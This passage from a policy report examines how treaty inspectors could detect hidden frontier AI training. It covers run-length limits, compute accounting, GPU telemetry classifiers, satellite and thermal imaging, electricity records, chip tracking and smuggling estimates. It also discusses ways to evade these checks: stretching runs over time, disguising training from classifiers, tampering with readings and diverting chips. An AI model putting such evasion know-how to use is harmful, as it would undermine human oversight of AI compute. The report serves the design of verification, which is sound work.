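The power column is also approximate. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Meta trained its Llama 3 model with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s in a 27 MW data centre. That run would have taken about 72 days under the formula. The data centre had 1.7 kilowatts of capacity per chip, so it would have been easier to find than the table implies.

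The table shows that a detection floor for facilities implies one for training runs only if there is a limit on how long a run can last. Suppose monitors could reliably find every facility above 10,000 H100e and nothing smaller. If secret runs never lasted more than a month, the largest run that monitors could miss would be about 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If runs could last a year, it would be 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above California's threshold, and if they could last two years, it would be 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

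If training runs last at most a year, monitors who want to rule out hidden runs above 10²⁷ FLOP have to find every facility of about 80,000 H100e or more. That minimum size falls to 8,000 H100e for runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and 800 for runs above 10²⁵. To enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, monitors would have to find clusters as small as 80 H100e, which draw about 80 kilowatts.

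Fast clusters also leave monitors little time to react. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days after it takes effect to find and declare their chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could do about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, enough for 40 training runs at the draft's compute limit.

### How long a run can last

According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods risk becoming obsolete. A very patient developer could still, in principle, do a huge run on a few chips.

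Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and wants a model by a deadline, T. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g. If the developer buys chips and starts training at time S, the total computation by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Starting a little later increases the total computation at rate g, because the chips are better, but reduces it at rate 1/(T − S), because less time remains. The two effects balance when T − S = 1/g, so this is the best length for the run. A longer run, started earlier, ends up with less computation.

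The best length for a training run depends on what is improving. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware improved at a rate of 0.28 a year, which by itself gives a best length of about 3.6 years. Better training methods have a similar effect because each FLOP achieves more, and including them reduced the best length to 1.2 years. When they also included growing budgets, with no new chips added during the run, the best length fell to 6.5 months.

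Epoch AI later updated the calculation to assume that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. These assumptions give g ≈ 1.4 and a maximum sensible run length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The length of the longest frontier runs has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so they should reach that limit around 2027.

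This argument applies to companies that compete to have the best model. A government hiding a run might not care whether a rival's model is better, and it might be unable to buy new chips without attracting attention. But even with a fixed set of chips and no competitors, very long runs make little sense while methods keep improving. Suppose a developer with 100 H100e wants to train a model that would need 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. Starting now, the run would take eight years. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the developer could wait two years, train for about 11 months, and finish less than three years from now.

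The argument gets weaker if progress slows. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans research into better training methods as well as large runs. If the ban slowed improvement in methods to 50% a year, the best length for a run on a fixed set of chips would rise from 11 months to about two and a half years. With no progress at all, obsolescence would not limit a run's length. Slowing research would therefore make long secret runs more attractive, and the treaty's monitors would have to allow for them.

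A longer training run has other drawbacks. Sevilla and colleagues mention Meta's log for an earlier model, OPT, which recorded so many failures that the company could not train continuously for more than a day or two on 128 servers. Staff can fix such failures, but a long project has to retain those staff and stop them from talking about it. Nobody knows the real chance that a project would be exposed in a given month, but if it were 5%, for example, and the months were independent, the chance of exposure would be 46% over one year and 71% over two.

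A one-year limit seems reasonable for most purposes today. It is longer than almost any commercial run and close to the top of Epoch AI's range. If a government might be hiding a run under a treaty that had slowed AI research, a limit of two or three years would be safer.

### Undeclared runs in known data centres

Besides hiding a data centre, a government or company could break the rules in one that everyone knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres and undeclared work in known ones as separate problems, as do Wasil and colleagues.

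A forbidden run could use only a tiny part of a large site's capacity. Lee estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, so one such run would have taken about 4% of the site's monthly capacity. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have taken about 0.2%, or roughly an hour and a half of the whole site's time.

Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double Fairwater's figure by the end of 2026. Applying the formula above to Colossus 2's estimated 1.1 million H100e gives about 56 GPT-4-sized runs a month, so the forecast looks right. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At that speed, the whole site could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten minutes.

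Outside sensors are of little use here. Satellite images could show how much the site was capable of, but not what it had done.

Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative called compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of every job its chips do, and inspectors check enough of the record to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. One way to check is to repeat some declared jobs in another data centre and compare the results. Both sides would have to trust that data centre not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

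The accounts would also have to be very complete. Based on Lee's 2025 estimate, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of the Atlanta site's computation in one month to rule out an extra GPT-4-sized run. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need to account for 99.8%, or more than 99.98% if that run could be spread over a year, because the site's total computation grows over time while the size of the run stays the same.

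Spreading a training run over more time does less to hide it when inspectors can examine the chips themselves. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyses a system in which inspectors regularly check a random sample of chips for traces of training. Suppose they check 100 of a site's 10,000 chips each month. If a run uses 1,000 chips for one month, they will check about ten of them. If it uses 100 chips for ten months, they will check about one a month, or ten in total. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Outside sensors, by contrast, may never distinguish a small enough facility from the buildings around it, however long it runs.

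### Telling training from other work

Inspectors could also monitor chips continuously. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) presents a classifier, a program that distinguishes training from other workloads. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It does not need access to the model, the data or the code, so a company could share the readings without revealing its main secrets.

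The classifier works because training takes about three times as many operations per token as using a model does, which affects how much energy the chips use and when.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on 1,404 runs, including AI training, use of finished models, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, across nine models of GPU. It classified 98.2% of the runs correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other runs as training. When they disguised training in ways the classifier had not encountered before, its average accuracy was above 90%, but in the hardest cases it identified only 43 to 87% of the disguised training.

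These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought a determined state could probably defeat this kind of classification. But the largest tests used eight GPUs, and a real site may have hundreds of thousands. The results also depend on the readings being genuine. If the data centre's owner is the suspect, the chips would need hardware that prevents the owner from altering the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari leave that problem to others.

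Even a 3% false-alarm rate causes trouble at a large site. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were secretly training a model, the classifier would correctly flag about 990 of them, but also about 3,000 chips doing other work, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be real. Inspectors could remove most random errors by looking for large groups of chips that the classifier flags for days at a time, but this wouldn't remove errors it makes consistently on some lawful kind of work. They could also change the threshold for flagging a chip. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would prefer fewer false alarms to avoid bothering its customers.

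Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognise than pretraining because much of it uses the same kind of computation as answering customers' queries. Training is therefore harder to distinguish from use than it was when developers trained models mostly on text.

The classifier also doesn't measure the size of a run. Most of the proposed treaties would allow small runs, so inspectors would still have to work out which chips were training the same model and for how long. Chips that counted their own operations would make this much easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started now, the new chips would be widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034.

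## What satellites, heat and power use reveal at each size

Outsiders have to find the building that holds a set of chips before they can ask what the chips are doing. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten made probably the most detailed public attempt so far to estimate how small that building can be and still be found. They examined what satellite images, aerial photographs and electricity records would show at sizes from 100,000 H100e down to 100. They concluded that outsiders can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW, if nobody has tried to hide them, and that the chances drop sharply below that size.

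The smallest training run that satellites can detect depends mainly on cooling equipment. The roof hides the chips, but satellites can see much of the equipment that removes their heat. That equipment changes with the size of the facility, and the smaller types are common on ordinary buildings.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s need about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking. Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. According to *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory, Google's Nebraska site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW to run its computing equipment, or about 120 MW per 100,000 H100 equivalents.

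A site this large is hard to overlook. It normally has its own substation to lower the voltage of the incoming supply, rows of diesel generators for backup and a lot of cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists found that analysts can identify these features in satellite images where each pixel covers 50 cm of ground. The main hall alone could be a warehouse, although warehouses usually have trucks and loading bays around their edges. Aluminium smelters and bitcoin mines can draw as much power, and some American bitcoin mines have a capacity of up to 500 MW.

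At 10,000 H100e, the facility fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It still has to get rid of 10 MW of heat, and typically uses either cooling towers, which evaporate water, or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers of this kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of large towers beside a small building is therefore a strong clue to such a facility.

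Cooling towers are limited evidence on their own, because 3% of a million small buildings is still 30,000 buildings with towers. Most of those probably have a small unit on the roof, so analysts also have to judge the towers' size and number.

A facility of 1,000 H100e draws about 1 MW, which a single roadside transformer can usually supply. Manufacturers' standard designs at this size use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with fans, placed on the roof or a concrete pad. Each can remove roughly 1 MW of heat, so the facility needs only one or two, plus perhaps a spare. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same machines.

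At 100 H100e, the equipment fits in a 12-metre shipping container and draws 100 kilowatts. A few ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units can cool it. About 43% of American commercial buildings have units like these, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing distinctive is visible from outside. Aerial photographs are much sharper than satellite images and can show a building's sides as well as its roof, but they don't reveal anything distinctive either.

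### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The claim that satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 MW rests on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

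Those four were the only facilities below 10 MW in the sample. The test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Even below 3.2 MW, four misses don't prove that the method is useless, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the classifier found, which makes its perfect score hard to interpret. Its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86% if it found 20 out of 20, or 97% if it found 100 out of 100. They also don't report how many ordinary buildings it wrongly flagged, so nobody can work out how much effort it would take to search a whole country.

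They consider a single study enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not enough to establish the size of the smallest detectable facility. More effort might turn up smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in open research.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic about searching by satellite. It considers images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic, and describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present". This is compatible with Clymer's results, which, as reported, only measure how well the classifier recognises a data centre in a picture of one. Finding one among a million pictures of other things is harder.

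### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

The best evidence on what outsiders can do in practice comes from Epoch AI's directory. Its *Methodology* gives examples of how the researchers start with a news report and use satellite images and permit records to find an exact location.

Researchers who had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centres by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio.

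Epoch AI looks for sites with outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Warehouses and factories may have one or two of these, but a site with all three is usually a modern AI data centre.

To estimate a site's power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure them. They have specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which let them predict how much heat a unit can remove from its type, floor area and the number and width of its fans. Then they calculate

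computing power (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the cooling also has to remove heat from power supplies and lights. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in its permit.

The method isn't always so accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with other figures, they were between 77% and 118% of those figures, and it expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. These numbers may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data.

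Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. The model's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled equipment for cooling towers. At some sites, the model can't produce an estimate because there is no external cooling equipment to measure. Epoch AI notes that this is true of New Carlisle in Indiana, the largest known AI data centre by power, so the estimate of 1,037 MW had to come from other evidence, including regulatory filings.

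Having several independent sources helps a good deal in estimating a site's power capacity. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the capacity of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A monitor studying a secret site in another country would probably have fewer documents to compare.

The directory has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that it covered sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Some of the difference may come from counting capacity instead of chips, since the big new sites have the fastest chips. But the list has also become much longer and now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power.

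Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so much of the capacity missing from its 46% coverage is in places it hasn't tried to list. The 46% is therefore not the chance that a given data centre would be found. Epoch AI does acknowledge that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW. Clymer's classifier succeeded at a tenth of that size, so images can reveal much smaller sites than a small research team has catalogued thoroughly.

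### Horinger, Ajman and Memphis

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied its method to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) concludes that the buildings in the north zone probably don't contain powerful AI chips, because their roofs have few or no cooling towers. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment, enough for an estimated 286 MW of computing power.

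The images also gave some evidence that the buildings were in use. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording the different colours. These and other signs indicated that three of the four buildings were running.

Estimating the computing speed was much harder. No image shows which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming chips start running four months after they are sold. They estimated 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, a wider spread than Epoch AI expects for power alone.

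Horinger also shows why the same limit in megawatts can allow different amounts of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing power in operation at 170 MW, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with Nvidia's newer chips, needs only 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. A 10 MW facility would therefore hold about 4,800 H100e if it used Huawei's chips and about 12,000 if it matched Colossus 2. Chinese facilities of a given computing speed should be easier to find as long as Huawei's chips remain less efficient.

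More efficient chips make training runs harder to detect. At the growth rates of the record-holding sites, each megawatt supports about 40% more computing speed every year. If satellites can find everything above 10 MW and get no better, the computing speed of the smallest facility they can find will double roughly every two years.

Nobody was trying to hide the Horinger site. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training large models, and Cottier and Bye found the site's main rivals by searching China's known data centre hubs. The study is good evidence that outsiders can measure a large foreign site without its owner's help, but much weaker evidence that they could discover a secret one.

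Satellites are more reliable for following construction, as the Federation of American Scientists found at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW data centre were complete. But an image from 3 April shows the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, which leaves time to collect many images. Free images with 10-metre resolution are enough to show land being cleared.

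The cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis suggested a capacity between 200 and 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The substations were more informative. The local utility had published a rating of 150 MW for one, and a newer one looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that the newer one could supply another 150 MW. The utility's announcements supported this inference.

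The Memphis site is also a rare case where aerial photographs exposed something a company didn't have permission for. By April 2025 it had 35 gas turbines, although its permits allowed only 15. A flight commissioned for the purpose photographed them, and xAI started removing the extra ones after public complaints. Everyone involved already knew where the site was, and the country allowed the flight. A government with something to hide can close its airspace to aircraft but not to satellites.

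### What thermal images add

An ordinary image shows that a building has cooling equipment, but rarely whether the equipment is running. Thermal cameras can often show this. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone flight over a 50 MW building at a data centre in Vineland that was due to open in October 2025. The cooling units were on the roof, but the whole roof was cold, so SynMax, which monitors construction projects for its customers, concluded that the building wasn't yet operating.

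Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because computing equipment gives off so much heat. A 10 MW facility on 2,000 square metres releases 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, about five times as much as strong midday sunlight delivers. However, much of this heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, so the roof may not look especially hot. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for steady temperatures, because chips and cooling that run constantly may keep a data centre within a narrow range all day while other buildings warm up and cool down.

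Thermal satellite images are much coarser than ordinary ones. The sharpest commercial ones come from the British company SatVu, whose HotSat-2 satellite went into orbit on 30 March 2026 and has a resolution of about 3.5 metres. A building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels at that resolution, enough to show which parts are warm. A shipping container covers only two or three, so it would be hard to tell apart from any other small warm object.

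SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the company's images can reveal when a data centre starts up, sometimes weeks before the owner announces it. That is plausible for a big site at a known location, although the article is advertising and gives no error rates. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but clouds block thermal radiation as well as visible light.

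Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometres, so photographing all of China once would take about 600,000 images. Finding buildings with an unusually steady temperature would require several images of each place at different times of day. For now, thermal satellites are much better for checking a suspicious site than for searching a country.

Heat also doesn't reveal what the chips are for. One of the images SatVu (2025) released to demonstrate its technology shows glowing substations and cooling equipment at a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that mines bitcoin.

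### Electricity records

Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night. A data centre's demand is high and fairly flat around the clock, so in principle an electricity company could pick one out from its billing records. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so demand can still vary somewhat with maintenance and idle time.

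A steady 10 MW customer stands out to an electricity company, but many other facilities fit that description. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Chip factories, paper mills and large hospital campuses also draw power day and night. At 1 MW, the possibilities also include hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 100 kW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility looks like any of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

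Another drawback of using electricity records to check on a foreign government is that they belong to the utility, which the suspected state may own. They would be most useful to a government policing companies on its own territory, or to inspectors with a treaty right to see them.

### The cost of false alarms

The table shows how quickly the number of similar places, and therefore possible false alarms, grows as the facility gets smaller. The data centre counts come from a July 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, and the shares of buildings come from the US survey, both as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

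| Facility (H100e) | Power | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | US commercial buildings with a similar type of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 3% have central chillers |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000–30,000 | 43% have packaged air conditioning |

The counts are more than three years old and predate most of the current building boom. Pilz and Heim were only 70% confident in their range for 10 MW, and it was probably too low even in 2023, because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centres that companies run for themselves. They made no estimate for 1 MW, so the 1 MW row gives only the limits implied by the other two rows.

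Suppose a country has a million buildings that could hold a small cluster, and ten of them do. A classifier that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in a thousand will be real. At 10 MW, there might be only 5,000 buildings that could hold a cluster. If ten of them did, the same classifier would produce about 50 false alarms, and one alarm in six would be real.

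A well-funded agency could check ten thousand false alarms. If each check took an analyst an hour, using sharper images and public records, the job would take five or six people a year. Later searches would take less work because analysts could skip many of the buildings already identified as, for example, hospitals or supermarkets. But if 1% of the alarms still looked suspicious after these checks, inspectors would have to visit 100 innocent buildings, probably in a country that opposed the inspections.

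Combining satellite images with electricity records helps detection. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent, so a building that looks ordinary from above may still have an unusual electricity bill. If each method wrongly flagged 1% of buildings and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only 100 of the million. In practice the errors would overlap. For example, a cold-storage warehouse has both large chillers outside and flat electricity demand because it runs refrigeration day and night. The true number of false alarms would lie between 100 and 10,000, and nobody has published a test that shows where.

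### Facilities that someone is trying to hide

All these results are for facilities that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

They reached this conclusion mainly by reasoning about how each signal could weaken. They had no test of concealed sites comparable to Clymer's test of ordinary ones, and they describe their treatment of the subject as incomplete. Seismologists could use two muffled nuclear explosions to estimate how well muffling works, but AI researchers have no public example of a large data centre that a state tried to hide and outsiders then found. Even a record of such cases would leave out the facilities that stayed hidden.

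Teague and colleagues judged underwater data centres a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, but didn't rule them out.

Besides satellites, governments can use sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already use geophysical methods of this kind to look for underground construction. The sensors have to be near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't search a whole country for hidden sites. Intercepted network traffic is also a weak clue, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the facility.

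Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellite images as a first filter for facilities of 10,000 H100e and above, followed by other evidence. Baker and colleagues likewise expect satellite, aerial and infrared images to be most useful when inspectors can visit suspicious sites. For smaller facilities, the first clue would more likely come from chip purchase records or from someone who worked there.

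## Counting chips, and evidence from people and money

A hidden data centre needs chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Many researchers would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This method, called chip accounting, compares the number of AI chips produced with the number whose owner and location monitors know. The difference is the largest number of chips that anyone could be hiding.

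### Why researchers would follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres because they expect the search to get harder. If developers can train one model across several sites, a cluster of 5,000 chips may be enough to worry about. A state that already has the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size. Rising efficiency also makes data centres harder to spot from their power use and heat, without making chips harder to count.

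*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, adds that governments can restrict who gets computing hardware because it is physical. They can't easily restrict access to data or algorithms, which people can copy.

The supply chain is narrow enough to make tracking practical. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if the tracking failed. They think a factory for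 frontier AI chips would have to be too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today.

China is a partial exception, because SMIC makes chips there for Huawei. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, so its data can't show which customers have them.

Tracking new chips doesn't account for the ones already sold. But if every new chip were tracked, monitors would only have to find the old ones once, when the agreement began, and any hidden stock would shrink as chips failed. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations.

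### Subtracting the chips with known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many frontier AI chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips and attributed 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers and about 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

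A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than the total unaccounted for, so a million H100e is a rough upper limit on its size. The limit is very loose, because that many in one place would draw about as much power as Colossus 2, and analysts would almost certainly find the site in satellite images.

The remainder mostly reflects gaps in public information, so it isn't evidence that anyone is hiding a million chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that there is no complete breakdown of the "Other" category, which covers everyone except the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers. Some chips are also still on their way to data centres. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips can take weeks or months more to start running.

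Epoch AI doesn't follow individual chips, so even the 15.7 million are only loosely "traced". It uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold, then divides them among customers using analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft and about 13% to Meta. This method is good enough to show who owns most of the world's chips, but its errors may be as large as the number of chips monitors are looking for. A 5% error in the world total would be a million chips.

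The remainder is a true upper limit only if companies also still have the chips they bought. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, describes a case where this is in doubt. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Someone counting chips from sales records would have treated all 136,000 as traced.

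The totals are also getting out of date, but Epoch AI's directory of data centres gives a rough way to update them. If its 15.1 gigawatts were 46% of the world's capacity in December 2026, then at 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100e the world had roughly 25 to 40 million H100e. The 46% is very uncertain, so the real range is wider. If 5% of that total were still unaccounted for, 1.3 to 2 million H100e would be missing from the count.

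Tracing may also be getting harder, because more companies are buying chips. Nvidia's five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and most of the growth came from other customers.

Chip accounting would have to become far more precise to rule out a forbidden training run. The table assumes 40% utilisation, as before, and a world stock of 22 million H100e, roughly the level at the end of 2025.

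| Run to rule out within a year (FLOP) | Hardware needed (H100e) | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.0004% |

An unexplained 5% is more than ten times too large even for the first row of the table. Inspectors who could check serial numbers against manufacturers' records would do much better than researchers who rely on published accounts. But to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by counting alone, they could lose track of at most about four chips per million.

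### Smuggling to China

Smuggling gives the best evidence of how much hardware can move when people try to avoid notice. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's computing capacity at the time and roughly a third of China's.

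Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and press reports of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80%.

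Most of the chips on the list come from two cases. Megaspeed accounts for 111,000 H100e, and prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. A rough calculation counts half of the Megaspeed chips, three quarters of the Supermicro chips and all of the rest, which gives about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, which reduces this to roughly 150,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000.

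The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and customers have to be able to find sellers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

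The two estimates are close, but they support each other less than two measurements would, because both depend on guesses about smuggling that nobody observed. Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch. Earlier studies by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk reached broadly similar totals, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based part of its model on the same figure.

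The publicly alleged cases amount to about 45% of Epoch AI's median estimate and less than a fifth of its upper estimate. Nearly 90% of the hardware in those cases comes from two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Before those two cases became public, a monitor relying on the public record would have found only about 30,000 H100e and missed most of the hardware.

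Smaller deals can also attract attention without being stopped. CNAS (2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. According to Epoch AI, the order was large enough that Nvidia staff inspected the site, but it remains on the list of alleged smuggling, which excludes attempts known to have failed.

Open records usually show much smaller amounts. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At the price of the Supermicro hardware, about $18,000 per H100e, those shipments would amount to about 750 H100e, or roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS counted only chips that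 the documents named, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low. The records are good evidence that smuggling happens, but they are of very little use for estimating its scale.

Military procurement records can also provide evidence of chip purchases. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military has published, and concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. A secret AI project would presumably publish fewer such documents.

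Smuggling is an imperfect test of what a state could hide under a treaty. Nobody was tracking each chip from the factory, and many of the smuggled chips went to ordinary customers who had no need to hide their data centres from satellites. Stricter controls would probably reduce the flow. But most of the known smugglers were private traders working for profit, and a government could put far more money and organisation into smuggling. Still, the figures show that hundreds of thousands of H100e can reach a country while outsiders learn of only part of the traffic, often long afterwards.

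### How much a state might hide under a treaty

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate how much hardware a state could hide under much stricter rules. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which imagines an agreement between the United States and China to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both sides can audit. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others.

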